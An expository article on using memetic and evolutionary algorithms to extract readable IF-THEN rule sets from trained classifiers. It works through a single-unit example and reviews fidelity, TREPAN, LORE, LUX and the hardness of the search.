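# Memetic Algorithms for Extracting Rules from Trained Classifiers

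## Opaque classifiers, rules and memetic algorithms

A memetic algorithm is a search method that combines an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions over many rounds, with a local search, which improves one candidate at a time through small changes. One use is to explain a trained classifier, such as a neural network. The candidates are then short sets of IF-THEN rules, and the aim is to find a set that a person can read and that gives the same answers as the classifier.

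### The classifier

A classifier takes numbers that describe a case, called features, and assigns the case to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might use a patient's age and blood pressure to choose between "disease" and "no disease". Training adjusts the classifier's internal parameters until it makes few errors on examples whose true class is already known. In a neural network, most of these parameters are weights on the connections between layers of simple units, and training gives none of them a readable meaning. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) explains a network with layers of 32 and 16 units. This network is tiny by current standards, but with ten input features it would contain 864 weights.

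People can observe an opaque classifier's predictions but cannot follow how it works. Kodavanti and colleagues cite failures of self-driving cars and racial and gender bias in health care as consequences of relying on such models. In *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, Hailesilassie (2016) stresses that rules are also useful for safety-critical systems, which someone must validate before use, because an expert can check the rules against what is known of the field.

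A network cut down to a single unit makes the problem small enough to check by hand, and it serves as the running example from here on. It has two features, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and every point of this unit square is equally likely to occur as an input. Its output is

f = sigmoid(10(x1 + x2 − 1)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and its output exceeds 0.5 exactly when z is positive. The classifier predicts class 1 when f exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when x1 + x2 exceeds 1, and class 0 otherwise. At (0.9, 0.4) the output is about 0.95, and at (0.2, 0.6) it is about 0.12. The border between the classes is a diagonal of the square, with half of the inputs on each side. Anyone who has the formula can follow this classifier, so it is opaque only by the convention that the rule search can query the class of a point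 and nothing else. The benefit of this example is that the share of inputs on which two models agree is an area of the square.

### Rules, rule sets and decision lists

A rule has an IF part, which joins one or more conditions on the features, and a THEN part, which names a class. A rule set combines several rules and adds a default class for inputs that none of them covers. If the rules stand in a fixed order and the first one that applies decides, the rule set is a decision list. Here is one for the running example:

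1. IF x1 ≤ 0.3 AND x2 ≤ 0.7 THEN class 0
2. IF x2 > 0.5 THEN class 1
3. Otherwise class 0 (the default)

The order of the rules matters. The point (0.2, 0.6) satisfies both rules. The list as written assigns it to class 0, as the classifier does, but swapping the rules would assign it to class 1. Ang (2009), in *Computational Intelligence Techniques for Data Analysis*, concludes that good rules belong at the top, since a rule has no effect on inputs that an earlier one has already classified. Some rule sets are unordered. In NeuroRule, every rule that applies adds a coefficient to its class, and the input is assigned to the class with the highest total. The default class is the most common one, so the rules can describe exceptions, such as the markers of a disease.

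The rules in the list above have three conditions in total. Researchers commonly use such condition counts to approximate comprehensibility, the ease with which a person can understand and use a rule set. The list's coverage, the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies, is 65%. The first rule covers an area of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the second adds 0.44, and the default handles the rest.

### Fidelity and accuracy

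Fidelity is the share of inputs for which the rule set and the classifier give the same class. Accuracy is the share for which a model gives the true class, so it can be computed for both the rule set and the classifier. The decision list has a fidelity of 0.81 over the whole square. The ten inputs below have invented true classes so that accuracy can be computed too.

| Input (x1, x2) | Classifier | Decision list | True class |
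|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0 | 0 (rule 1) | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.6) | 0 | 0 (rule 1) | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.8) | 0 | 1 (rule 2) | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.9) | 1 | 1 (rule 2) | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.7) | 1 | 1 (rule 2) | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1 (rule 2) | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 1 | 0 (default) | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0 | 0 (default) | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.1) | 0 | 0 (default) | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 1 | 1 (rule 2) | 1 |

The list agrees with the classifier on eight of the ten rows, so its fidelity is 80%. It predicts the true class on seven, so its accuracy is 70%. The classifier is also 70% accurate, which shows that two equally accurate models can make different predictions. At (0.2, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.6) the list repeats the classifier's errors, which raises its fidelity but lowers its accuracy. At (0.1, 0.8) the list is right and the classifier is wrong, which lowers the list's fidelity.

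With two classes, fidelity limits how far the list's accuracy can differ from the classifier's. The classifier is right on seven rows, and the list disagrees with it on two. The list would have been right on five rows if both disagreements had fallen where the classifier was right, and on nine if both had fallen on its errors. A rule set with 99% fidelity can therefore be at most one percentage point less accurate than the classifier.

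That reassurance does not extend to models that predict quantities. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to it (a surrogate is a simple model that imitates a more complex one). The surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67. The network itself scored 0.87 on the actual costs, and a linear model fitted directly to the data scored 0.78. The surrogate therefore reproduced most of the network's behaviour but missed the part that made the network more accurate than a linear model.

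### Extraction and induction

Rule extraction looks for rules that reproduce the classifier column of the table, whereas rule induction uses no trained classifier and looks for rules that reproduce the column of true classes. Hailesilassie adopts the definition of rule extraction in Mark Craven's 1996 dissertation, which is the task of producing, from a trained network and its training data, a description that people can understand and that comes close to the network's predictions. A trained classifier also gives the search more data to use because, as *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) points out, it will label any combination of features, including ones that the training data lack.

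Ang objects that extraction takes two steps, training the network and then finding the rules, so either may be at fault when the result disappoints. Learning rules directly from the data avoids this problem. Kodavanti and colleagues argue for extraction on the grounds that rule sets evolved on the data seldom perform as well as a network, that the best of them are often too complex to read, and that the original data may no longer be available. Ang's objection matters to someone who only wants a readable model of the task, but much less to someone who must account for a classifier already in use, because rules learned from the data may not describe that classifier's decisions at all.

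Many papers use "rule extraction" both for extracting rules from a trained classifier and for learning them from data. Ang uses the phrase for extraction from trained networks in his introduction, and then for an algorithm that learns rules from data sets. *An evolutionary memetic algorithm for rule extraction* (Ang, Tan and Mamun, 2010) uses it in the second sense in its title. *Fuzzy rule extraction by bacterial memetic algorithms* (2009) also starts from a training set. *A new memetic approach for the classification rules extraction problem* (2013) aims for better accuracy than a standard genetic algorithm, which is the goal of induction. Outside memetic work, *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) gives the heading "Rule Extraction" to a procedure whose input is a data set with the class column removed. The phrase in a title therefore doesn't show which task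 a paper addresses, and the reader has to check what the algorithm compares its rules with.

### Reading the network or only its answers

Research on rule extraction in the strict sense began in the late 1980s. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers and found that the first method appeared in 1988, and that work surged in the 1990s, declined, and recently revived. They sort the methods by how much each one uses the network's internal structure, a division that dates from a 1995 taxonomy.

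Decompositional methods examine a network's internals. They find rules for each hidden and output unit, then combine them into rules that link inputs to classes. The running example has only one unit, with weights of 10 and 10 and a constant of −10, so the method can directly read off IF x1 + x2 > 1 THEN class 1. This rule has one condition and perfect fidelity. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call such a rule oblique because its border runs at an angle to the axes.

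Pedagogical methods use only a classifier's inputs and outputs. TREPAN, the best-known early example, queries the network and grows a decision tree from the answers. If a pedagogical method is restricted to conditions on single features, such as x2 > 0.5, it can only approximate the diagonal in the running example with a staircase, and no finite staircase matches it exactly. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) claims more broadly that every method which approximates a finished network by rules leaves an irreducible gap in fidelity. The oblique rule shows that this claim is too broad when only the predicted classes are compared, but the more common rules with single-feature conditions do leave such a gap.

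Eclectic methods mix the two approaches. They examine the network's units but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs. Hailesilassie describes one by Hruschka and Ebecken in which a genetic algorithm groups the activity of the hidden units, and the rules then relate inputs to these groups. Unlike a memetic search over rule sets, this genetic algorithm does not evolve the rules themselves.

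*NEUROLOGIC* (2025) states that decompositional methods, which look inside the network, typically scale only to very small networks because the search space grows exponentially with the number of features. *Bern2Edge* (2026) describes one of them, ECLAIRE, as scaling better. Both papers introduce competing methods, so neither assessment is neutral. Pedagogical methods avoid this particular difficulty because they search without examining the network's layers, however many there are.

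An evolutionary search that scores rule sets by their agreement with the classifier is pedagogical, and it does not require the classifier to be a neural network. For a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, taking rules directly from the model's structure is more attractive, because each path from the root of a tree to a leaf is already a rule. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) distinguishes between methods that take rules from the trees and methods that fit rules to the forest's predictions.

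Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour on all inputs, while a local one accounts for a single prediction. Two popular local methods are LIME, which varies one input slightly and fits a linear surrogate to the resulting outputs, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using a formula from game theory. Gradient-based explanations also usually start from one input. Kodavanti and colleagues argue that a doctor also needs rules that stay the same across all patients. A decision list can provide both kinds of explanation. For (0.2, 0.6), its first rule offers a reason for class 0. But it cannot explain the classifier's prediction for (0.9, 0.4), because the list and the classifier disagree there.

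### One generation of the search

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, often random ones, and repeats a cycle called a generation. In each generation, it first gives every candidate a score, called its fitness. It then selects parents, favoring the fitter candidates, and makes new candidates from them by crossover and mutation. For rule extraction, the natural fitness score is fidelity on a sample of inputs. NeuroRule uses this score, which Kodavanti and colleagues call the accuracy objective.

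One parent could be the decision list above, with a fidelity of 0.81, and the other a poorer list with a fidelity of 0.66, whose only rule is IF x1 > 0.8 THEN class 1, with default class 0. Crossover combines parts of both. If it places the second parent's rule after the two rules of the first, the child has a fidelity of 0.87, higher than either parent's. Mutation then makes a random change to the child. If it moves the threshold in rule 2 from 0.5 to 0.7, fidelity drops back to 0.81. The algorithm scores the child and keeps the better candidates for the next generation. It stops after a set number of generations or when the candidates stop improving.

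A memetic algorithm inserts a local search into this cycle, commonly just before the new candidates compete. In the example, the local search fine-tunes a threshold in the rules that evolution has arranged. It first tries the neighbouring thresholds 0.6 and 0.8, which give 0.85 and 0.78, and keeps 0.6. It then tries 0.5, which gives 0.87, and keeps that. A threshold of 0.4 brings no further gain, so the search stops, and the child enters the competition with 0.87 instead of 0.81.

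In *A Tutorial for Competent Memetic Algorithms*, Krasnogor and Smith (2005) define memetic algorithms as evolutionary algorithms with one or more phases of local search in their cycle. Pablo Moscato coined the name in 1989 from Richard Dawkins's "meme", a unit of culture that people can refine as they pass it on. According to *Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), the only biological justification for most memetic algorithms is the analogy with learning during a lifetime.

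*Design, Evaluation and Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) gives a typical version of the template, in which local search improves every member of the first generation and every new candidate after that. Krasnogor and Smith consider this too narrow as a definition because designers also choose which candidates to improve, at what point in the cycle, and how much computation to spend on each. Many stop the local search before it reaches a point where no small change improves the candidate.

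By this definition, NeuroRule is evolutionary but not memetic, because it changes its rule sets only by crossover and mutation. The algorithm of Ang and colleagues is memetic, because a local search tunes the rules' parameters in every generation, but it learns rules from labelled data instead of extracting them from a trained classifier.

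## Querying the classifier to make data for the rules

The memetic algorithm of Ang and colleagues scores rule sets against a column of class labels, and the search works the same way wherever the labels came from. In principle, this makes it easy to use their algorithm, or any other rule learner, to explain a classifier. The user chooses a set of inputs, replaces the true labels with the classifier's predictions, and runs the learner. The score then measures the rules' fidelity to the classifier instead of their accuracy.

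### The same search with a new target

In the running example, the classifier is wrong on three of the ten inputs, so relabelling changes three labels. The table shows the effect on two candidates, the earlier decision list and the same list without its first rule, which leaves only IF x2 > 0.5 THEN class 1, with default class 0.

| | True class | Classifier's answer | Decision list | One-rule list |
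|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.8) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Matches with the true classes, all ten inputs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Matches with the classifier's answers, all ten inputs | 7 | 10 | 8 | 7 |

A search would rank the one-rule list higher if it used the true classes, and the longer list higher if it used the classifier's answers. The lists classify only one input differently, (0.2, 0.6), which the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier had made no errors on these inputs, relabelling them would have changed nothing.

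Experiments show the same dependence on the classifier's errors. In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) trained a small network on each of four public data sets, then fitted one decision tree to the true labels and another to the network's answers on the same training inputs. On survey data about contraceptive use, where the network was right in only 65% of test cases, fitting to the network's answers raised the tree's fidelity from 0.820 to 0.936. On nursery admissions, where the network was 99% accurate, both trees reached 0.984. For contraceptive use, the tree fitted to the network's answers was also more accurate (65.1% against 61.0%), probably because the network had smoothed out some of the noise in the survey.

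The classifier needs to be queried only once per input, because its outputs can be stored and reused. Suppose a search with a population of 100 rule sets runs for 50 generations on 1,000 inputs. It scores 5,000 rule sets and makes five million comparisons, but needs only 1,000 queries. Adding a local search adds rule sets to score but no queries. This matters when the classifier is slow or its owner charges for each call. Methods that generate new inputs during the search save less, since each new input needs its own query.

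### Where the inputs come from

The training data are the obvious first choice, because they contain only combinations of features that really occur. Their weakness is that the classifier was fitted to them and makes few errors there, so its answers closely match the true labels. When Lal and Mithal checked their relabelled trees on the test inputs that the network got wrong, fidelity fell from 0.949 to 0.855 on income data and from 0.951 to 0.385 on car data. The 0.385 probably rests on only 13 inputs, but fidelity fell on all four data sets, and a classifier's errors are often what people most want explained. Lal and Mithal had an interest in this result, since their own method extracts rules from the network's weights and has perfect fidelity by construction.

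New data work just as well as training data, and they need no labels. A bank can use last month's loan applications before it knows who will repay. New inputs are also the right ones for measuring fidelity, because the search has not fitted its rules to them.

Random points within each feature's range can be generated without any data and in unlimited numbers. This makes them attractive when the original data are gone, a situation in which Kodavanti and colleagues tested NeuroRule. However, drawing each feature independently ignores correlations and can produce impossible combinations. For example, a loan classifier might use an applicant's age, from 20 to 80, and years in work, from 0 to 50. If a program draws both values independently and uniformly, 15% of its applicants will have more years in work than their age. The classifier will still assign each of them a class, although nothing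 in its training constrained the answer, and the rule search will add conditions to reproduce it.

Drawing each feature from its own observed distribution makes the individual values realistic but not their combinations. It can produce a 22-year-old with 35 years of work experience, because both values are common in the data. Sampling from a model of the joint distribution would avoid most such cases, but that model has to be fitted to data first, and any errors in it carry over into the generated inputs.

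Queries can also concentrate on points near the decision boundary, where a small change in the input changes the class. These points show where a rule's thresholds should lie. None of the ten inputs in the running example has an x2 between 0.4 and 0.6, so a rule with the condition x2 > 0.45 scores the same as one with x2 > 0.55, and a local search has no basis for choosing between them. Querying the classifier at a few points in this gap would show which rule matches it better.

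Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Over the whole unit square, the decision list has a fidelity of 0.81. If x1 and x2 were always equal in practice, every real input would lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the list and the classifier always agree, so fidelity would be 1. Among points where x1 + x2 is within 0.1 of the border value 1, fidelity is only 0.55. The list and the classifier are the same in all three cases, so a fidelity score means little without a description of the inputs. Whoever picks the inputs can make a misleading surrogate look faithful.

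The effect can be large on real data. For the income data, Lal and Mithal's method produced 12,802 rules that together match the network on every possible input. Only 553 of them apply to any training example, and discarding the other 96% lowered fidelity on the test data from 1 to 0.992. Most of the rules therefore describe how the network treats kinds of people who were absent from the training data. Whether an explanation should include those rules depends on its purpose. A bank explaining last year's decisions can leave them out, but an engineer who wants to know what happens when the applicants change needs them.

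### TREPAN

In the early 1990s, most extraction methods searched a network for rules. Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, proposed treating extraction as a learning problem instead, since querying a network takes little computation. They developed the idea further in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, which introduced TREPAN.

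An ordinary decision tree learner divides its data at every split, so it soon has few examples left for choosing the next one. One of the data sets in the paper describes 303 heart patients, and four successive even splits would leave about 19 in each branch. TREPAN avoids this shortage by querying the network. It first replaces the labels of all training examples with the network's predictions. Before it chooses a split, it collects the training examples that reach that point of the tree and generates more until it has at least 1,000. The generated examples must satisfy every condition on the path from the root, and the network labels them too.

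TREPAN expands the branch where it expects the largest gain in fidelity. It estimates this gain by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the branch by the share of those that the tree currently classifies differently from the network. A split can test whether "at least 2 of these 3 conditions hold", which is more compact than the equivalent set of IF-THEN rules. TREPAN stops growing a branch when further queries make it very likely that nearly all inputs there belong to one class. In the experiments, the tree also had a limit of 15 splits.

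The invented examples have the correlation problem because TREPAN draws each feature from its own distribution. On a branch for applicants under 25, it would still draw their years in work from the distribution for all ages. But Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real test examples, so their figures do not count a tree's agreement with the network on impossible inputs.

| Data set | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of a tree learned from the data (C4.5) | Accuracy of the TREPAN tree | Fidelity of the TREPAN tree |
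|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On all four data sets the extracted tree was more accurate than the tree learned directly from the data, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters. This answers part of Ang's objection that extraction adds a second step where things can go wrong. The cause of the improvement is unclear from this comparison, because TREPAN had different labels, more examples and richer splits than C4.5. Lal and Mithal used a simplified TREPAN that only relabels the training data. It was more accurate than the ordinary tree on three of their four data sets, though on one of the three by only 0.2 percentage points, so the labels alone seem to account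 for some of the gain.

The extracted trees also had fewer splits, with 10 instead of 155 on protein-coding DNA. But they did not always have fewer conditions in total, because a split can contain several. On heart disease, the extracted tree had 20.8 conditions on average, compared with 17.5 for C4.5.

Because TREPAN is a pedagogical method, it also works on learned models other than networks, as Craven (1996) notes in his dissertation. It does not use an evolutionary algorithm.

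### LORE and the evolution of inputs

Researchers in this area first used evolutionary algorithms to generate queries. *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks* (Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya, 1999) used a genetic algorithm to query a network and collect typical inputs, then passed a selected subset to a standard tree learner. The best-known method of this type is LORE, from *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018). It explains one prediction at a time, on the premise that the boundary between classes may be very complicated overall but is usually simple near a single input.

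LORE starts from the instance to be explained, such as a rejected loan applicant, and proceeds as follows.

1. A genetic algorithm makes 500 copies of the instance and evolves them for ten generations. Crossover swaps feature values between two candidates. Mutation replaces a value with a random one from that feature's observed distribution. The fitness of a candidate is s + (1 − d) − e. Here s is 1 if the classifier gives the candidate the same class as the instance and 0 otherwise, d is its distance from the instance on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is 1 if it is still an exact copy and 0 otherwise. A candidate of the same class at distance 0.1 scores 1.9, while an unchanged copy scores 1.
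2. A second run does the same but sets s to 1 for candidates of the other class. It produces close neighbours that the classifier treats differently.
3. A standard learner fits a decision tree to the roughly 1,000 neighbours, with the classifier's answers as labels.
4. The path that the instance follows through the tree becomes the rule that explains the prediction.
5. Each path that ends in the other class is a possible counterfactual rule, which describes a change that would reverse the decision. LORE keeps the paths with the fewest conditions that the instance fails to meet.

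The later journal version, *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, illustrates the last two steps with a 22-year-old clerk who has an income of 800 and no car. The tree gives the rule IF age ≤ 25 AND job = clerk AND income ≤ 900 THEN deny. Four paths lead to "grant". LORE reports two of them, which require an income above 900 or a different job, because the applicant fails only one condition on each. The applicant fails two conditions on each of the other paths, which also require an age above 25.

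LORE evolves inputs, in this case invented loan applicants, and then an ordinary tree learner produces all the rules in one pass. A memetic rule search instead evolves rule sets, and its inputs can stay fixed. LORE also has no local search. Its results are evidence about ways to choose queries, but they cannot show that evolution is good at finding rules.

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three data sets, which covered income, credit and defendants' risk of reoffending. The classifiers were random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. To test whether the genetic algorithm was worth the effort, they also built trees from neighbours obtained in simpler ways. The table gives averages over all data sets and classifiers.

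| Source of the neighbours | Agreement on the explained instance | F1 on the neighbours | Agreement on counterfactual instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (LORE) | 0.962 | 0.993 | 0.588 |
| The 100 closest real instances | 0.924 | 0.855 | 0.349 |
| The same plus random instances | 0.946 | 0.904 | 0.494 |
| The same, resampled to balance the classes | 0.968 | 0.965 | 0.491 |

The middle column shows what the paper calls fidelity. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, instead of the plain share of agreement. More importantly, it compares tree and classifier on the same neighbours that the learner used to build the tree. Each row therefore uses different inputs, and part of LORE's lead may only mean that its neighbours are easier to classify. The comparison with a single global tree has the same problem. On the credit data, LORE scored 0.988 on invented neighbours,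 while the global tree scored 0.571 on real test instances. On the explained instances, which are the same for both, the gap was much smaller, at 0.925 to 0.880.

The fairest comparison in the table is how often the tree and the classifier agree on the explained instance, and random neighbours with balanced classes did slightly better on it than evolved ones. The genetic algorithm made a clearer difference for counterfactuals, but the tree and the classifier still agreed on only 59% of the counterfactual instances. About four in ten of the suggested changes would therefore not have changed the classifier's decision, which is a serious defect in advice to a rejected applicant.

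LORE agreed with the classifier on the explained instance more often than LIME did in six of nine combinations of data set and classifier. LIME did better in the other three, most clearly for the neural network on income data, where it agreed 99.8% of the time against LORE's 91.8%. When LORE was run ten times on the same instances, the average overlap between the features in its rules, measured as shared features divided by all features used, was between 0.69 and 0.87. Two runs may therefore give different reasons for the same decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. Anchor, which also produces local rules, was less stable than LORE in every combination.

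### Later versions

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2022) address this instability in *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules*. Their new version still uses a genetic algorithm to generate neighbours, but it generates several neighbourhoods for the same instance, fits a tree to each, and merges the trees into one before extracting rules. Users can also declare which features cannot change, so the method no longer suggests impossible changes such as lowering an applicant's age. It handles more than two classes and extends to images and text.

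Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, object to the use of invented neighbours. They found that LORE and a similar method, EXPLAN, grow "phantom branches", which are parts of the tree that contain only synthetic points. A counterfactual rule from such a branch may require an applicant to have a combination of features that no real person has, such as more years of employment than of life. Mutating one feature at a time makes such combinations more likely, although LORE's preference for close neighbours should limit them.

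Bobek and Nalepa's method, LUX, relies mainly on clusters of real instances near the decision boundary. It adds synthetic points sparingly, using SHAP values to choose directions likely to lead towards the boundary. It also allows oblique conditions, such as x1 + x2 > 1. In a comparison on 57 real data sets, LUX ranked ahead of LORE, EXPLAN and Anchor on fidelity, consistency between runs and avoiding phantom branches. This lead is unsurprising, since Bobek and Nalepa designed LUX with these criteria in mind. They concede that it becomes slow and uses a lot of memory on large data sets. Unlike random sampling, it also needs real data to start from.

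## Why evolution is combined with local search

Once the classifier has labelled the inputs, the search must find a short rule set that agrees with as many of those labels as possible. It has to choose which rules to include and where to set their thresholds. Evolution is better suited to choosing the rules and local search to setting the thresholds, which is the main argument for combining the two methods. The experiments on this combination concern rule induction, so their results do not apply directly to rule extraction.

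### How many rule sets there are

Take a modest problem with ten features and ten possible thresholds for each. A condition picks a feature, a threshold and a direction (≤ or >), so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 conditions, 20 for each feature. A rule may use one feature, one of 45 pairs or one of 120 triples. If it has at most three conditions, all on different features, the number of possible IF parts is

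200 + 45 × 20² + 120 × 20³ = 978,200.

With two classes for the THEN part, this makes 1,956,400 rules. A computer can score them all individually in minutes. But there are about 2.4 × 10²⁹ ways to choose five of them, and scoring every set at a billion per second would take more than seven trillion years. For decision lists the number is 120 times larger, because five rules can be ordered in 120 ways. Many of these sets make identical predictions, but the search cannot identify them without scoring them.

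The value of a rule depends on the rules around it, so scoring rules one at a time and keeping the best five does not work, although it would be much easier. In the running example, the rule IF x1 ≤ 0.3 AND x2 ≤ 0.7 THEN class 0 adds nothing on its own, because the default class is already 0 and fidelity is 0.50 with or without the rule. Placed above IF x2 > 0.5 THEN class 1, the same rule raises fidelity from 0.75 to 0.81.

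### Choosing rules within a budget

Matt, Ziegler and colleagues (2022), in *A Nested Genetic Algorithm for Explaining Classification Data Sets with Decision Rules*, give the choice of rules a precise form. They start from a fixed pool of candidate rules and look for the subset that maximises

(number of inputs covered) − ε × (number of conflicts).

A conflict occurs when two chosen rules apply to the same input but assign it to different classes, and ε is the penalty for each conflict. The subset must also stay within limits on the total number of conditions and the total number of classification errors.

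This is a version of the budgeted maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Matt and colleagues take their labels from data, so their task is rule induction, although they speak of extracting rules. They note that a user could replace these labels with a model's predictions to describe the model instead. That would not make the problem easier, because its difficulty does not depend on where the labels come from.

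Rule extraction can query the classifier on any input, but the problem is still hard. *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) proves that finding an optimal decision tree for a function is NP-hard even for a learner that can query the function, and mentions converting an accurate but inscrutable model into a readable one as a case of this problem. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the result to learners that only need to come within a constant factor of the smallest tree. It also cites a 2006 proof that learning DNF formulas with queries is hard. A DNF formula is in effect a rule set in which every rule predicts the same class and the other class is the default.

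These worst-case results make it very unlikely that a fast method could always find the best rule set, but a particular classifier may still be easy to describe. An evolutionary algorithm can find a good rule set without proving that no better one exists, and that can be enough for someone who wants an explanation.

An ordinary genetic algorithm did badly on the budgeted problem. Matt and colleagues trained between 24 and 108 decision trees on each of ten data sets and turned every path into a candidate rule. The pools ranged from 64 rules for iris flowers to 5,575 for tic-tac-toe positions. A candidate solution is a string of bits, one per rule, where 1 means that the rule is in the set. Crossover and random bit flips mostly produced sets that exceeded a budget, and the few that did not were no better than their parents, so the population stayed the same between generations. When they started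 this algorithm from the solutions of a fast greedy method, its average coverage on all ten data sets exactly matched the greedy method's.

To fix this, Matt and colleagues nested two more genetic algorithms inside the main one. The first finds starting sets that stay within both budgets. The second finds mutations that add some rules and remove others so that the totals hardly change, which makes a set likely to stay within the budgets. One such mutation might swap a rule with three conditions and two errors for another with the same counts. After each crossover, the main algorithm applies these mutations in sequence, keeps only those that raise the score, and stops when none of them does. Matt and colleagues call this sequence a "super-mutation" and compare it to hill climbing. It is a local search, so their nested genetic algorithm is memetic under Krasnogor and Smith's definition.

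With this change the algorithm beat the greedy method on all ten data sets, by 1.2 to 8.8 percentage points of coverage. For the iris data it found a set of three rules with four conditions, which covers 94% of the flowers and makes two errors:

- IF petal length ≤ 2.45 THEN setosa
- IF petal width > 0.8 AND petal length ≤ 4.75 THEN versicolor
- IF petal width > 1.75 THEN virginica

An ordinary decision tree that classifies all 150 flowers correctly has 34 conditions when written as rules. However, the nested algorithm took between 1.3 and 39 times as long as the greedy method. The greedy method makes random choices and keeps the best of several attempts, so it could have used the extra time for more attempts. The comparison does not show how much that would have reduced the difference in results. The local search also made the candidates more alike by moving them to the same few local optima.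 The algorithm stopped when the whole population consisted of copies of one rule set.

Since the pool is fixed, this method can only use thresholds from the original decision trees. It cannot move a threshold from 0.5 to 0.4.

### Tuning the thresholds

The usual way to tune a number is to follow the slope of the score, but fidelity on a finite sample has no useful slope. In the running example, the rule IF x2 > t THEN class 1 matches the classifier on seven of the ten inputs for every t in the empty gap from 0.4 to just below 0.6. When t drops just below 0.4, the rule also covers (0.9, 0.4), and the number of matches jumps to eight. The derivative of fidelity with respect to t is therefore zero except at such jumps, where it does not exist, so a method that follows the derivative from t = 0.5 would never move.

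A local search needs no derivative, since it only tries another threshold and compares the scores. A small sample can mislead it, though. Over the whole unit square, a threshold of 0.35 has a fidelity of 0.73, compared with 0.75 for 0.5, so the eighth match is due to the particular ten inputs sampled. With thousands of queried inputs, the steps in the measured fidelity become tiny, and it stays close to the true fidelity.

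A rule with two thresholds shows how much tuning can gain. Consider

IF x1 > a AND x2 > b THEN class 1,

with default class 0 and a + b at most 1. The rule and the classifier disagree on three triangles of the unit square. Two of them contain class 1 inputs that the rule misses, because x1 is at most a or x2 is at most b. Their areas are a²/2 and b²/2. The third contains class 0 inputs that the rule wrongly assigns to class 1, and its area is (1 − a − b)²/2. The total error is

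[a² + b² + (1 − a − b)²] / 2.

The numbers a, b and 1 − a − b add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. The best thresholds are therefore both 1/3, which gives a fidelity of 0.833, compared with 0.75 when both are 0.5. A local search that lowers one threshold at a time in steps of 0.1 achieves nearly all of this gain in five trials.

| Trial | a | b | Fidelity | Result |
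|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | |
| Lower a | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.79 | Kept |
| Lower a | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.81 | Kept |
| Lower a | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.81 | No gain |
| Lower b | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.83 | Kept |
| Lower b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.83 | No gain |

Steps of 0.01 from (0.3, 0.4) then bring fidelity to 0.833.

Crossover that exchanges whole rules cannot find this gain, because a child's thresholds all come from its parents. If no rule in the population has thresholds near 1/3, no number of exchanges will create one. Crossover can still improve fidelity by adding rules. Suppose another parent contributes IF x1 > 0.8 AND x2 > 0.2 THEN class 1. Together with the untuned rule, this gives a fidelity of 0.81, which is still lower than the tuned rule's and takes four conditions instead of two. Bacardit and Krasnogor (2006), in *Smart Crossover Operator with Multiple Parents for a Pittsburgh Learning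 Classifier System*, pool the rules of two or more parents and select a minimal subset for the child, which improves the choice of rules but does not change their thresholds.

Plain evolution can also tune a rule, because mutation can create new thresholds. At the start, a mutation that replaces a or b with a random number between 0 and 1 improves the rule half of the time, but at (0.3, 0.4) only 5% of such mutations do. If the rule is one of ten with three conditions each, only one threshold mutation in 15 changes a or b, so only one in 300 improves the rule. Local search avoids most of these wasted mutations near the optimum.

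Several methods make the local search itself faster. Nel (2004), in *A Memetic Genetic Program for Knowledge Discovery*, lengthens the steps as long as they succeed. In his worked example, a threshold starts at 19 and its best value is 25. The search tries 18, which is worse, so it reverses direction. It improves at 20 and 21, then moves by 3 to 24 and by 6 to 30, which is too far. It returns to 24, moves by 1 to 25, and stops when 26 proves worse. Krȩtowski (2008), in *A Memetic Algorithm for Global Induction of Decision Trees*, restricts most operators to thresholds halfway between neighbouring examples of different classes, which skips many values that cannot improve the score.

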